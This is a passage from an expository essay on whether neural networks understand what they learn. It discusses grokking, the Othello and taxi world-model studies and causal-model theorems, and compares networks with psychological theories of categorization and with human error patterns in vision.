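In other experiments, networks found a general rule with less help. In one of the clearest, the network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and has to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For example, 110 + 5 = 115, so the answer is 2. This is a classification task with 113 labels and 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

Freeborn trained a small transformer on 60% of the pairs. It soon got almost all of these right but did badly on the other 40%, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After thousands more training steps, its accuracy on that 40% rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

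In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what such a network computes after the jump. Imagine a wheel with 113 evenly spaced marks. Turning it by 110 marks and then by 5 more leaves it 2 marks past where it started. Their network represented numbers as rotations of this kind and combined them using rules from trigonometry, such as

cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v.

This lets it calculate the angle for a sum from the angles for the two numbers. Freeborn found signs of the same method in his network. He broke down its scores for all 12,769 pairs into waves, and a few frequencies dominated. A memorised list would have produced scores spread over many frequencies.

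The jump depended on weight decay, a penalty for large weights that the researchers add to the loss. Once a network has memorised its training answers, the ordinary loss does little to change it, just as it does little to make a cow classifier learn shape once the grass predicts the labels. The penalty keeps pushing the network towards simpler solutions. According to Freeborn, a network trained without it goes on memorising indefinitely.

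Few critics would dismiss this as curve fitting, but the achievement is narrow. The network can't add 200 and 5, because it has no input for 200. It also has so few possible inputs that a test on all the remaining pairs covers every case, which no test of an orbit network can do.

Freeborn's other example is a network with 4,481 weights that learned the shape of a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. He gave it 262,144 points in space, each labelled with a number that is zero on the surface and nonzero elsewhere. The training data contained no explicit information about holes. He extracted the surface where the trained network's output was zero, and it formed a single connected piece with exactly one hole. Freeborn counts this as understanding a global property of the shape from purely local information.

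This is a weaker case than the addition network. Any sufficiently accurate approximation of those numbers will have a surface with one hole, so accurate prediction guarantees the hole. By contrast, a network can predict where a planet will be without computing the force on it. A separate program also had to extract the surface and count the holes. Freeborn treats that program as part of the system, but a critic could say that the program, rather than the network, did the understanding.

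### A game board that nobody showed the network

A network trained on the board game Othello provides some of the best-known evidence for a world model. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Whether a move is legal can therefore depend on discs all over the board. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on lists of moves. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board, but it learned to predict legal moves with very high accuracy, even when they left a large share of the possible games out of its training data.

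The researchers tested whether the network kept track of the board by using probes, which are small, separate models that learn to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. The best probes were wrong about whether a square was black, white or empty about 2% of the time, or a little over one square per board. The same kind of probe failed on a network with random weights, so the information came from training and not just from the network's design.

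A successful probe shows only that the information is present in a form the probe can extract. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) treats the claim that the network uses this information as a separate one that needs its own evidence. A powerful probe may also do much of the computation itself. In Othello, for example, the moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could calculate the board from a copy of the moves. This is why many researchers prefer linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums.

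A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, because a probe tests only for the categories its designer chose. Linear probes did poorly when they had to classify the discs as black or white. Nanda later showed that they worked well when the categories were "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of the player about to move. The earlier results were poor because of the researchers' choice of categories, since the information was there in a simple form.

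Li and colleagues therefore also changed the network's activity so that the probe would read a different colour on one square, while leaving the list of moves alone. The network's predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that could never occur in a real game, which memorised games could hardly explain. It is strong evidence that the network used its record of the board to choose moves.

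Vafa and colleagues later found that training on Othello didn't make a transformer more inclined to rely on the board when it learned new tasks. On their probe, it scored 0.70 for giving the same board the same prediction and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. When they fine-tuned other networks to output the whole board, the networks often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. The networks had apparently recovered enough of the board to do what their training rewarded. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, since a network can use a record of the board to choose its next move without using it for anything else.

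### The taxi that lost its place

Chen and colleagues cite the Othello network as evidence for model-based understanding, and a network trained on taxi routes as evidence against it. In the taxi study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) mapped Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and trained transformers on routes through it. Each route listed a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "southeast". The next turns the networks predicted were legal nearly 100% of the time.

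Legal turns are weak evidence that a network has learned the street map. Vafa and colleagues compare them to moves in a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full, but it has no information about the board. The researchers therefore tested longer sequences. If two routes lead to the same intersection, for example, a network with an accurate map should accept the same continuations after both. The networks often failed such tests. When the researchers reconstructed a map from the networks' routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The networks also did much worse when forced to take detours.

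For two years this was a leading example of good predictions without a good model. Then Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside one of these networks, which had learned from random routes, and found a highly accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could use the network's activity to tell with at least 90% accuracy whether the taxi was there. To test whether the network used this information, they altered its activity to move the taxi's apparent position next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network then output, at least once, the turn that would reach the destination from there.

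The researchers tested the streets by activating the pattern for one intersection, specifying a turn, and checking which other intersection's pattern became more active. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. The network also encoded the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed this encoding, the taxi still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

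The impossible streets arose because the network failed to track its position on the map. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity, so interference from other intersections can overwhelm a weak signal for the right one. The network then outputs a turn that would be legal somewhere else. This happened mostly on routes unlike those in training. Training routes began 9 moves from their destination, while test routes typically began 32 moves away. The network made at least one illegal move on 8.5% of the test routes. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the interference, the probability of an illegal move fell by 63–90%, depending on the type of error.

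Intersections that allow the same turns also have similar patterns, so if the taxi network confuses two of them, it will usually still make a legal turn. This resembles the Othello networks' errors, in which the board was wrong but the legal moves were right. It partly protects the taxi network, because a legal turn gives the network time to correct its position.

The tests of continuations had a related problem. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. They could identify the correct intersection from the network's activity after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. Those pairs failed because the later moves led to conditions in which the network no longer tracked the taxi's location.

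Chen and colleagues' second example therefore no longer counts against model-based understanding in the way they describe, but it still counts against the network's abilities. When Beckmann and colleagues repeatedly forced the taxi away from its destination, it made an illegal move on 25.6% of routes, so having an excellent map did not make it a reliable driver. People can have the same problem, and we don't usually conclude that someone who gets lost in fog has never learned the streets.

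### When success requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked how well a system must perform to guarantee that it has learned how its data arise. They proved that if a system makes nearly the best possible decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment, an approximate causal model of that environment can be recovered from its decisions. A causal model correctly predicts what would happen if someone intervened, as well as what usually occurs together. The recovered model is more accurate the closer the decisions are to the best possible, and it is exact when they are perfect.

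The barometer example shows how decisions can reveal causes. As before, storms occur on 10% of days, but on 80% of the days when the needle reads low. Suppose that it reads low on 10% of days. A forecaster reads the needle and has to say whether a storm is more likely than not. We tell the forecaster that, on a fraction q of days chosen at random, somebody has pushed the needle down by hand. If the barometer only indicates storms, the chance of a storm when the needle is low becomes

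(0.08 + 0.02q) / (0.1 + 0.9q).

This falls below one half when q passes about 0.07, so a good forecaster switches from "storm" to "no storm" at that point. If low needles caused storms, the chance would remain 80% for every q, and a good forecaster would never switch. We can therefore discover what causes what by watching when the forecaster's answer changes. Richens and Everitt's proof uses many such switching points to reconstruct the causal connections and their strengths.

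The theorem assumes that the system's decision does not affect the outcome it is scored against. This holds when a network labels a photograph, but not when it steers a taxi. The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, and the theorem excludes a few finely balanced environments in which some causes make no difference to the best decision. The theorem also assumes that the system receives information about which change has occurred. This makes the theorem stronger, because adapting is harder without that information.

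The most demanding condition is the range of changes, which includes fixing or shifting any variable that influences the outcome, and any random mixture of such changes. No network described here comes close to meeting this condition. The chest X-ray networks that relied on the hospital did badly after just one change, a move to Indiana. Richens and Everitt expect a system that copes with fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model, but their theorem does not establish how large a part.

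The theorem also limits what training can achieve. Weather records alone can't show whether barometers indicate storms or cause them, so no method can learn from those records, however many there are, what to predict after someone pushes the needle. The network needs records of interventions, or an assumption that rules out one of the two possibilities.

Richens and Everitt say their result shows that robust control requires understanding, in the sense of having a causal model. Someone who holds a model-based account may disagree, because the theorem shows that an investigator could recover a causal model from the system's decisions but doesn't require any part of the system to work like one. An enormous table that listed the best decision for every change would meet the theorem's conditions. It would contain the causal information, but it would just be a larger version of LOOK-UP.

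### Fractured understanding

Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis is that networks have a real but "fractured" understanding. He thinks a network's knowledge is usually a patchwork of rules that each work in a limited area. Some rules may hold only in the training data, and the same neurons may encode several of the quantities the rules use. A small, irrelevant change to an input can therefore move it from an area where the network does well to one where it does badly.

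He gives three reasons to expect this. A large network can represent very many patchwork solutions. Training improves the network in small steps, so it tends to find a set of rules that work locally before it finds a general one. And once the patchwork has made the loss low enough, there is little pressure to replace it. The addition network did replace its patchwork, because weight decay kept up the pressure and there was a simple rule to find. Language models seem not to have done the same for ordinary arithmetic. Freeborn cites a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that such models combine many rules of thumb instead of memorising sums or following the general method.

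The hypothesis is hard to refute because Freeborn accepts that some networks do better. He also accepts that much human understanding is patchy. For example, someone who catches balls reliably on Earth would probably miss them on the moon. The taxi network's routes also made its map look badly broken when the map was nearly complete. Uneven performance is therefore weak evidence that the underlying representation is fragmented.

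Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, describe the opposite case, a network with perfect outputs and a disorderly internal structure. They compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so the picture shows all of the network's outputs. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The second had the same design but started with random weights, and the researchers trained it by gradient descent to copy the first network's picture.

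The two skulls look identical. Each neuron has an activity value at every pixel, so its activity can also be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network shows a jumble of patterns, with no symmetry until the final layer. Changing single weights in the bred network could open the mouth or make the skull wink, while similar changes in the trained network produced only meaningless distortions.

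Kumar and colleagues call the jumble a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes the two sides of the face separately, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. They argue that this could make it harder for networks to learn new things, even if it has no effect on what they already do. On an ability-based account of understanding, the two networks rate equally if drawing this skull is the only ability that counts. They can rate differently only if the ability to produce other faces counts too.

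The comparison is striking, but the bred network had an unusual history. People had selected pictures over many generations, which favours networks that produce interesting new pictures when changed slightly. The other network was trained only to copy a single picture, so its training did not favour this property. An image classifier trained on a million photographs differs from it because representing what the photographs have in common may help reduce the classifier's loss.

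Kumar and colleagues also tested GPT-3, a larger language model from 2020. When they asked how many things someone has if they have 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it incorrectly answered 10 in all three. They infer that GPT-3 used different procedures to count stationery and poultry. They may be right, but the taxi network also gave wrong answers that seemed to come from a broken model, and the researchers found the real cause only by examining the inside of the network.

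## How do people sort things and extend patterns?

People who compare networks with humans often assume that humans recognise a cow because they understand what a cow is. Psychologists have spent decades testing how people sort things, and some of their best models closely resemble the calculation in a network's last layer. Psychologists can't rewrite the activity in a person's brain as researchers did with the taxi network, so they have to work out the process by looking at which items people find easy, which they get wrong, and what they do with new ones.

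### No feature that every vehicle shares

In 1953, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that the things a word covers may be related like members of a family, where each resembles some of the others but no single feature is common to all of them. He doubted the traditional view that a category has a definition, which is a set of features that all its members have and nothing else has.

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested the idea on six categories, including vehicles, fruit and furniture. They chose 20 members of each, ranging from typical to odd, such as "car" and "elevator" for vehicles. They asked 400 students to each list the features of six items. In four of the categories, only one feature applied to all 20 members, and in the other two none did. Even the shared features were poor definitions, since "you eat it" is true of every fruit but also of bread.

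The researchers weighted each feature by the number of category members that had it, then scored each item by adding up its features' weights. If 12 of the 20 vehicles had wheels and 9 had engines, an item with both would get 21 points from those two features. Other people had already rated how well each item fitted their idea of the category. The two rankings agreed closely, with correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 means an identical order.

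The five most typical vehicles had 36 features in common, while the five least typical had two. Rosch and Mervis think this explains why people feel sure that a definition exists even when they can't produce one. When people hear the word "vehicle", they think of cars and buses, which do have a lot in common.

One explanation of these results, prototype theory, is that people store a summary of each category, such as an average member, and assign a new item to the category whose summary it most resembles. Rosch and Mervis were careful not to claim this, since they were describing how categories are structured and not how people process them.

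### Remembered examples

People could also favour typical items without storing any summary, because a typical item resembles many of the examples they remember. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people judge a new item only by its similarity to stored examples. In their theory, each difference between two items has a value from 0 to 1, and the similarity is the product of these values. If every difference has a value of 0.3, two items that differ in two ways have a similarity of 0.09. A single difference with a value near zero makes two items dissimilar however many features they share, which is why people don't mistake a mannequin for a human being.

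Comparing the two theories required an item that was close to its category's prototype but resembled members of the other category. The experiment used cards with shapes that varied in colour, form, size and number, and each card was written as four digits. For example, 1110 might be one large red triangle and 1010 one large red circle. Thirty-two people learned by trial and error that five cards belonged to category A (1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111) and four to category B (1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000). The most common value of each digit among the A cards is 1, so the prototype of A is 1111.

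| | Card 1110 | Card 1010 |
|---|---|---|
| Differences from the prototype of A | 1 | 2 |
| Other A cards only one difference away | 1 | 2 |
| B cards only one difference away | 2 | 0 |
| Probability of answering "A", at 0.3 per difference | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Average errors while learning | 4.9 | 3.3 |

Prototype theory predicts that 1110 should be easier to learn, but people made more errors on it, as the theory of stored examples predicts. However, the experiment favours memory because people saw the same nine cards up to 16 times, and they don't learn everyday categories such as dogs that way. Even so, 13 of the 32 people never got through all nine cards without a mistake.

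In 1986 the psychologist Robert Nosofsky extended the theory to features that vary by degree, such as size or brightness. Each item becomes a point in a space, and similarity falls exponentially with the distance d between two points:

similarity = e^(−d)

P(A) = total similarity to the A examples / total similarity to all examples

The full model also has a constant that sets how fast similarity falls with distance, and weights that stretch the dimensions a person attends to. If a new item is at distances 1 and 2 from two A examples and 3 from a B example, the similarities are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050. The probability of answering "A" is then 0.503 / 0.553, or about 0.91.

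The exponential pattern also appears when people sort objects without being told the categories. *Unsupervised categorization as similarity-based generalization* reports that the probability that people put two objects in the same group falls exponentially as the objects become less alike.

### The same formula in a network's last layer

Softmax also raises e to a power for each option and divides each result by the total. If each category has one stored point, and the category's score is minus the distance to that point, Nosofsky's formula is softmax.

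The match with a network is even closer if similarity depends on the squared distance, as it does in many prototype models. For an input x and a prototype m, minus the squared distance is −x² + 2mx − m². The −x² is the same for every category, and softmax depends only on differences between scores, so it cancels. This leaves 2mx − m², which is the input multiplied by a weight, 2m, plus a bias, −m². With prototypes at 1 for A and 3 for B, an input of 1.5 has squared distances of 0.25 and 2.25. The weighted sums are 2 × 1.5 − 1 = 2 for A and 6 × 1.5 − 9 = 0 for B. Both pairs differ by 2, so the probability of A is 0.88 either way.

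A classifier's last layer can do exactly what a simple prototype model does. But gradient descent sets the layer's weights to reduce the loss, so they need not correspond to an average member of the category, as a prototype does. A network also learns the representation that its last layer uses, whereas the psychological models start from features that somebody has already measured.

Like softmax, the psychological formula has no output for "none of these". If the new item in Nosofsky's example were 100 units further from every example, all three similarities would shrink by the same factor and the probability of "A" would still be 0.91.

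### Predicting what people call a photograph

Psychologists long tested these models on simple shapes because nobody knew which features people use for real objects. *Capturing human categorization of natural images* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) took the features from neural networks. In the study, 2,570 people made 511,400 judgements, sorting the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10 into the dataset's ten categories. The average person agreed with the official labels 95% of the time.

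The researchers described each photograph in five ways: its raw pixels, a hand-designed summary of its edges, the representation of a network trained without labels, and the representations of two ordinary classifiers with accuracies of 82% and 93%. They put each description into prototype and exemplar formulas (an exemplar is a stored example). In most versions, they used some of the photographs to adjust how much each dimension counted, then predicted people's answers for the rest.

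The choice of description mattered far more than the choice of formula. Both classifiers' representations predicted people's answers well, while the other three predicted them poorly. The labels probably contributed to this difference, since people had supplied the categories that the classifiers learned.

The best formulas also predicted people's answers better than the stronger classifier's own softmax probabilities did, mostly on ambiguous pictures. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the formulas had many numbers tuned to human answers and the softmax version had one. But penalising models for extra adjustable numbers hardly changed the ranking.

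Prototypes did about as well as stored examples here, although they do worse in most laboratory studies. Simulations by Battleday and colleagues suggest that the number of dimensions helps explain the difference. When items have only a few dimensions, comparing them with one average per category can be too crude to separate complicated categories. With hundreds of dimensions, there are so many ways to draw a simple boundary that the average is usually enough. Training a classifier also helps prototypes, because it shapes the representations so that simple boundaries work, although the two kinds of formula also did about equally well on raw pixels.

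These results show that similarity, measured with a network's own features, accounts for much of how people label small photographs. They don't prove that people calculate distances to an average cat. A formula can predict people's labels without describing what happens in their heads, just as the orbit network predicted the planets' motion very accurately without using Newton's law.

### The raccoon and the skunk

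In 1985 Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin, who had earlier championed stored examples, argued that similarity can't explain categories on its own. A plum and a lawnmower have endlessly many things in common, since both weigh less than 1,000 kilograms, both weigh less than 1,001, and so on. Something has to determine which features count, which is a form of the problem Goodman raised with "grue".

Murphy and Medin answered that people's categories belong to theories, meaning everyday beliefs about how the world works. If a party guest jumps into the pool fully dressed, we may conclude that he is drunk. Almost no one would list jumping into pools as a feature of drunk people, but drunkenness would explain it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts*, part of the dissatisfaction with prototypes was that they portrayed people as too passive. A prototype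 adjusts to new examples, but people have little room to revise it by thinking.

The psychologist Frank Keil devised the best-known test. He told children about a raccoon that doctors had dyed black with a white stripe and fitted with a container of foul-smelling liquid. He then showed them a picture of the result, which looked just like a skunk, and asked whether the animal was a raccoon or a skunk. Other stories were about manufactured things, such as a coffeepot that somebody sawed up and turned into a birdfeeder.

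JoVE, a journal of filmed experiments, describes a version with 16 stories for children aged five, seven and nine. An answer scores 1 if the child says the thing has changed category, 2 if the child is unsure, and 3 if the child says it hasn't changed. For manufactured things the average was about 1.25 at every age, so children generally said that a coffeepot made into a birdfeeder was now a birdfeeder. For animals the average rose with age. Five-year-olds were undecided or went by appearance, while older children more often said that the animal was still a raccoon.

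A model that used only the similarity of the final picture would have to answer "skunk". Adding features such as "had raccoon parents" and weighting them heavily could correct the answer, but the correction would then come from the theory, which determines that parentage matters for animals and not for coffeepots.

A photograph classifier would presumably answer "skunk" too, but so would a nine-year-old who saw only the last picture. The children had also heard the story, so testing whether a model classifies raccoons the way they do would require giving it the story as well. Researchers can't do that with a network that takes only pixels as input.

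Children also use categories to work out what they can't see. Gelman (1988), in *The Development of Induction within Natural Kind and Artifact Categories*, taught them facts such as "this apple has pectin inside" and asked whether the same was true of another apple, a banana or a stereo. She notes that in earlier studies, children as young as three drew such conclusions from an object's category.

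*Neural Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares two simple network designs for inferring an object's unobserved properties from its observed ones. The first connects every property directly to every other, which takes 4,950 connections for 100 properties. The second connects each property to one central unit for the category, which takes only 100. Observed properties activate the central unit, which then activates the unobserved ones. For example, we notice that Socrates speaks and walks upright, class him as human, and infer that he is mortal. However, the second design can't easily store exceptions, such as a link between two properties that holds only for some members of the category.

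Whether or not brains work like the second design, it shows that an ordinary image classifier lacks a way to infer further properties from a label. The classifier only calculates the label from the properties, whereas a person who has decided that something is an apple also expects it to have seeds.

### Learning from one example

People can also learn some categories from a single example. In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people one handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked them to pick out the same character, drawn by someone else, from 20 characters in that alphabet. People were wrong 4.5% of the time, compared with 95% for random guessing. A standard convolutional network was wrong 13.5% of the time, although it had trained on characters from 30 other alphabets.

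The researchers' own program was wrong only 3.3% of the time. It represented each character as a sequence of pen strokes and compared two characters by working out how well the strokes behind one could have produced the other. At the time, this looked like good evidence that learning from one example requires a model of how the example is made.

Networks without one have since overtaken people. In 2017 a network that compared pairs of characters by switching back and forth between them reduced the error to 1.5%. Another design from that year, the prototypical network, reached 96% accuracy on an easier version of the task that mixed characters from different alphabets. It learns a representation from many known characters, then labels a new drawing by applying softmax to the negative squared distance between the drawing's representation and each category's average. With one example per category,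 the average is just that example. The prototype formula is enough if the representation is good.

It is a little misleading to say that these networks learn from one example, because they were first trained on many other characters. The same is true of the people, who had been reading and writing for most of their lives.

People can also do the other tasks, which were to draw new versions of a character they have seen once, split it into strokes, and invent others that would suit the same alphabet. In a 2019 review, Lake and his colleagues found that networks had made much less progress on these tasks than on recognition. By 2023, image-generating networks had begun to catch up with people at drawing new versions, though their drawings were still less original and recognisable.

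### Extending a curve

Psychologists also study a human counterpart of regression, called function learning. In these experiments, a person sees one quantity, such as the length of a bar, predicts another, and then sees the right answer. After many rounds, the experimenter tests the person on lengths outside the range they practised.

In 1997, Edward DeLosh, Jerome Busemeyer and Mark McDaniel had people practise predicting a value from the length of a bar, with the two related by a straight line or one of two curves. When tested on bars outside the practised range, people continued the trend in roughly straight lines, even when the true function curved. If they had simply reused the answer for the most similar bar, their predictions would have levelled off. The researchers explained the results with a model that stores examples and, for a new input, starts from the nearest one and follows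 the slope between it and its neighbours.

Suppose a learner of this kind has stored the squares of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The last two squares are 0.81 and 1, so the slope is 0.19 / 0.1 = 1.9, and the learner predicts 1 + 1.9 × 2 = 4.8 at x = 3. The ten-piece ReLU network gave the same wrong answer for the same reason.

Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky exposed this preference in 2007. They trained one person on a set of points, then used that person's answers to train the next, in chains of nine people. Some chains began with a rising line, others with a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random points, but almost all ended with a rising straight line. Each learner shifted the data slightly towards what people expect, until the answers reflected little else.

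People can also extend patterns that aren't straight lines. In 2004 Lewis Bott and Evan Heit found that people who had learned a pattern that repeatedly rose and fell could continue it beyond the training range, whereas Xu and colleagues' ReLU networks failed to extrapolate cosines. Anyone who notices that the answers are squares can also find the answer for 3 by multiplying 3 by 3. People seem to fall back on a straight line when they haven't found a rule.

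### Do only networks match patterns?

People match patterns too, and this may be most of what they do when they label a small photograph or extend an unfamiliar curve. These experiments therefore make it hard to argue that people understand categories while networks only match patterns. If matching patterns ruled out understanding, much of ordinary human recognition would not count as understanding.

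Despite this similarity, networks lack some of what people have. A nine-year-old who is told that an animal had an operation can judge that it is still a raccoon, even if it no longer looks like one. A classifier that takes in pixels and outputs one of ten labels can't receive that information or express what follows from it. It can therefore do much less with the category, so it understands less on an ability-based account. It also falls short on a model-based account, because it has no representation of the parents and insides that make the animal a raccoon to an older child. These limits don't necessarily apply to a model that also reads text.

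The older children's answer is only partly right, though. *Childhood essentialism* (2025) describes the expectation that members of a category share hidden features as a cognitive bias, not a fact about the world. Biologists don't find a single inner ingredient that all raccoons have and nothing else has. The children's theory can be partly false and still be a kind of understanding, as Newton's was.

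Many of the five-year-olds went by appearance even after hearing the whole story, but few people would say that they understood nothing about raccoons. This makes them the harder case for anyone who argues that, because a classifier goes by appearance, it doesn't understand raccoons. As with the child who recognises cats, the best reason to treat the five-year-olds differently is that they have related abilities, such as guessing that one raccoon probably has the same insides as another.

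## Do people and machines make the same mistakes?

A five-year-old and a photograph classifier might both call the altered raccoon a skunk, but giving the same answer doesn't show that they reached it in the same way. Getting the same score doesn't show this either. Two students can each get 90% in a maths exam when one is weak at algebra and the other at geometry, and a teacher would find the difference by looking at which questions each got wrong.

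Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) compared the mistakes of people and networks in *Beyond accuracy*. If two observers recognise objects by the same process, they should find the same pictures hard. But observers who find the same pictures hard may still use different processes. Quicksort and Mergesort, for example, sort a list through different steps but always return the same result, and the LOOK-UP and EQUATION systems that Chen and colleagues imagined can also give the same answers. So different errors are good evidence of different processing, but shared errors are weaker evidence of similar processing.

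### Counting shared errors

Accurate observers agree on most pictures simply because both are usually right. Suppose two observers each label 90% of pictures correctly and their errors are unrelated. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the pictures and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82% by chance. (Agreement here means only that both are right or both are wrong, even if they choose different wrong labels.) Error consistency measures how far two observers err on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

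error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two observers actually agree on 88% of the pictures, their error consistency is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. The table shows this example for 100 pictures.

| | Both right | Both wrong | Only one right | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 81 | 1 | 18 | 0 |
| Agreement on 88% | 84 | 4 | 12 | 0.33 |
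| Identical errors | 90 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two observers are equally accurate, error consistency can be read as the share of pictures on which the second observer copies the first, if the second answers independently on the rest. For example, we would expect a value of 0.33 if the second observer copied the first on a third of the pictures.

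Error consistency is harder to interpret when accuracies differ. Suppose a person labels 75% of pictures correctly, a network labels 95% correctly, and the person also mislabels every picture the network gets wrong. They are both right or both wrong on 80% of the pictures, but chance alone would produce 72.5%, so their error consistency is only 0.27. No network with that accuracy could score higher against that person, and a perfect network would score zero against anyone who makes mistakes. A low score can therefore mean that a network is much better than people rather than that it works differently.

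### People and networks on distorted pictures

On clear photographs, people and good networks make too few errors to compare, so researchers distort the pictures. In one of the 2020 experiments, ten people and a set of convolutional networks labelled the pictures whose shape and texture conflict. The average error consistency was 0.331 between two people and 0.068, barely above chance, between people and the standard network ResNet-50.

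The networks agreed with each other far more than with people. CORnet-S, modelled on the primate visual system, was at the time the leading model on a benchmark of similarity to the brain. Its error consistency was 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50.

A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) published a larger study, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, and photographs with added noise or reduced contrast. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. The researchers also tested 52 networks on the same pictures.

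The best networks matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets but still made different errors from people. Noisy Student, the most accurate, labelled 82.9% of the pictures correctly and had an error consistency with people of 0.169. ResNet-50 labelled only 55.9% correctly, but its error consistency was slightly higher, at 0.208. The vision-language model CLIP had the highest, at 0.281.

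These averages combine two patterns. On 12 of the sets, the best networks were more accurate than people, and more accurate networks didn't make more humanlike errors. On the other five, including sketches and silhouettes, people were more accurate, and the networks closest to human accuracy also made more humanlike errors. On sketches, some networks agreed with people more than with other networks.

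Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks with quite different designs agreed so well with each other because they had learned the same shortcuts from the same data. To test this, they compared ResNet-50 with a network of a different design trained on the same pictures, and with another ResNet-50 trained on pictures repainted in the style of paintings. On sketches, its error consistency was 0.74 with the different design and 0.44 with the other ResNet-50. On repainted pictures the figures were 0.56 and 0.09, although on silhouettes they were almost equal. Part of the difference between people and networks may therefore come from what they have seen rather than from how brains and networks work.

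Klein and colleagues later rechecked the 2021 results, which had no margins of error. The gap between people and machines remained, but most differences between networks were too small to be reliable. The researchers recommend at least 1,000 pictures per observer, because even with 400 the margin of error can span about 0.2. They also point out that two people usually have similar accuracies, which gives a pair of people an advantage over a person paired with a network.

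### Measuring difficulty by human performance

Averaging over all these pictures mixes easy ones with some that nobody can recognise. Comparing distortions at the same "level" doesn't solve this, because blur and noise have no common unit. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) therefore places 65 conditions from the 2021 data on one scale, according to how much each reduced human accuracy. A condition is one kind of distortion at one strength, such as a particular amount of blur.

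They first converted each accuracy a into a logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%. A condition's score is then

(average logit on distorted pictures − average logit on undistorted pictures) / standard deviation on undistorted pictures.

On undistorted pictures, the average logit was about 2.14, equivalent to 89% accuracy, and the standard deviation was 0.28. If people label 70% of some blurred pictures correctly, the logit is 0.85 and the score is (0.85 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −4.6. Pictures with only fine detail left can get the same score as blurred pictures, although the two kinds look nothing alike.

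The scores fell into four groups. In the reference group, people did about as well as on undistorted pictures. In the near-OOD group their accuracy dropped moderately, and in the far-OOD group it dropped a lot. In the extreme group they were guessing, so Xu and colleagues left that group out of the comparison with networks. People did no better than chance in 11 of the 65 conditions.

Xu and colleagues measured error consistency and how often two observers chose the same wrong label when both were wrong. They divided each network's agreement with people by the agreement between people, so a score of 1 would mean a network agrees with people as much as people agree with each other.

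Among the 31 models tested, vision-language models were the most consistently human-like. Of the other two families, convolutional networks made errors that were more human-like than those of vision transformers (which apply the transformer design to patches of an image) on moderately hard pictures, but less human-like on very hard ones. An average over all the conditions would have hidden this reversal. On some of the very hard pictures, the convolutional networks' agreement with people was close to zero. The paper's introduction gives the opposite order for the two families, but its statistical tests support the order described here.

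No model came near the level of agreement between people. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that people share more of the visual features they rely on with each other than with any model. The comparison between model families is less conclusive because the families differed in training data as well as design, and the researchers say they can't tell which matters more.

On at least one task, some newer models' errors overlap with people's as much as people's errors overlap with each other's. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes that ten people had labelled in an earlier experiment. The people were right 71.9% of the time, and 34 of the models did better. The average error consistency between two people was 0.489. Only four models matched or exceeded that when compared with people: Claude Opus 4.6, which scored highest at 0.589,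 GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7, the successor to Opus 4.6, was more accurate but scored only 0.329.

These scores are imprecise because they come from 80 pictures, and the margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the human average. Scores for individual pairs of people varied widely, from 0.150 to 0.812, so a model can agree with people better than some people agree with each other. This doesn't contradict the result of Xu and colleagues, who tested older models on other kinds of pictures.

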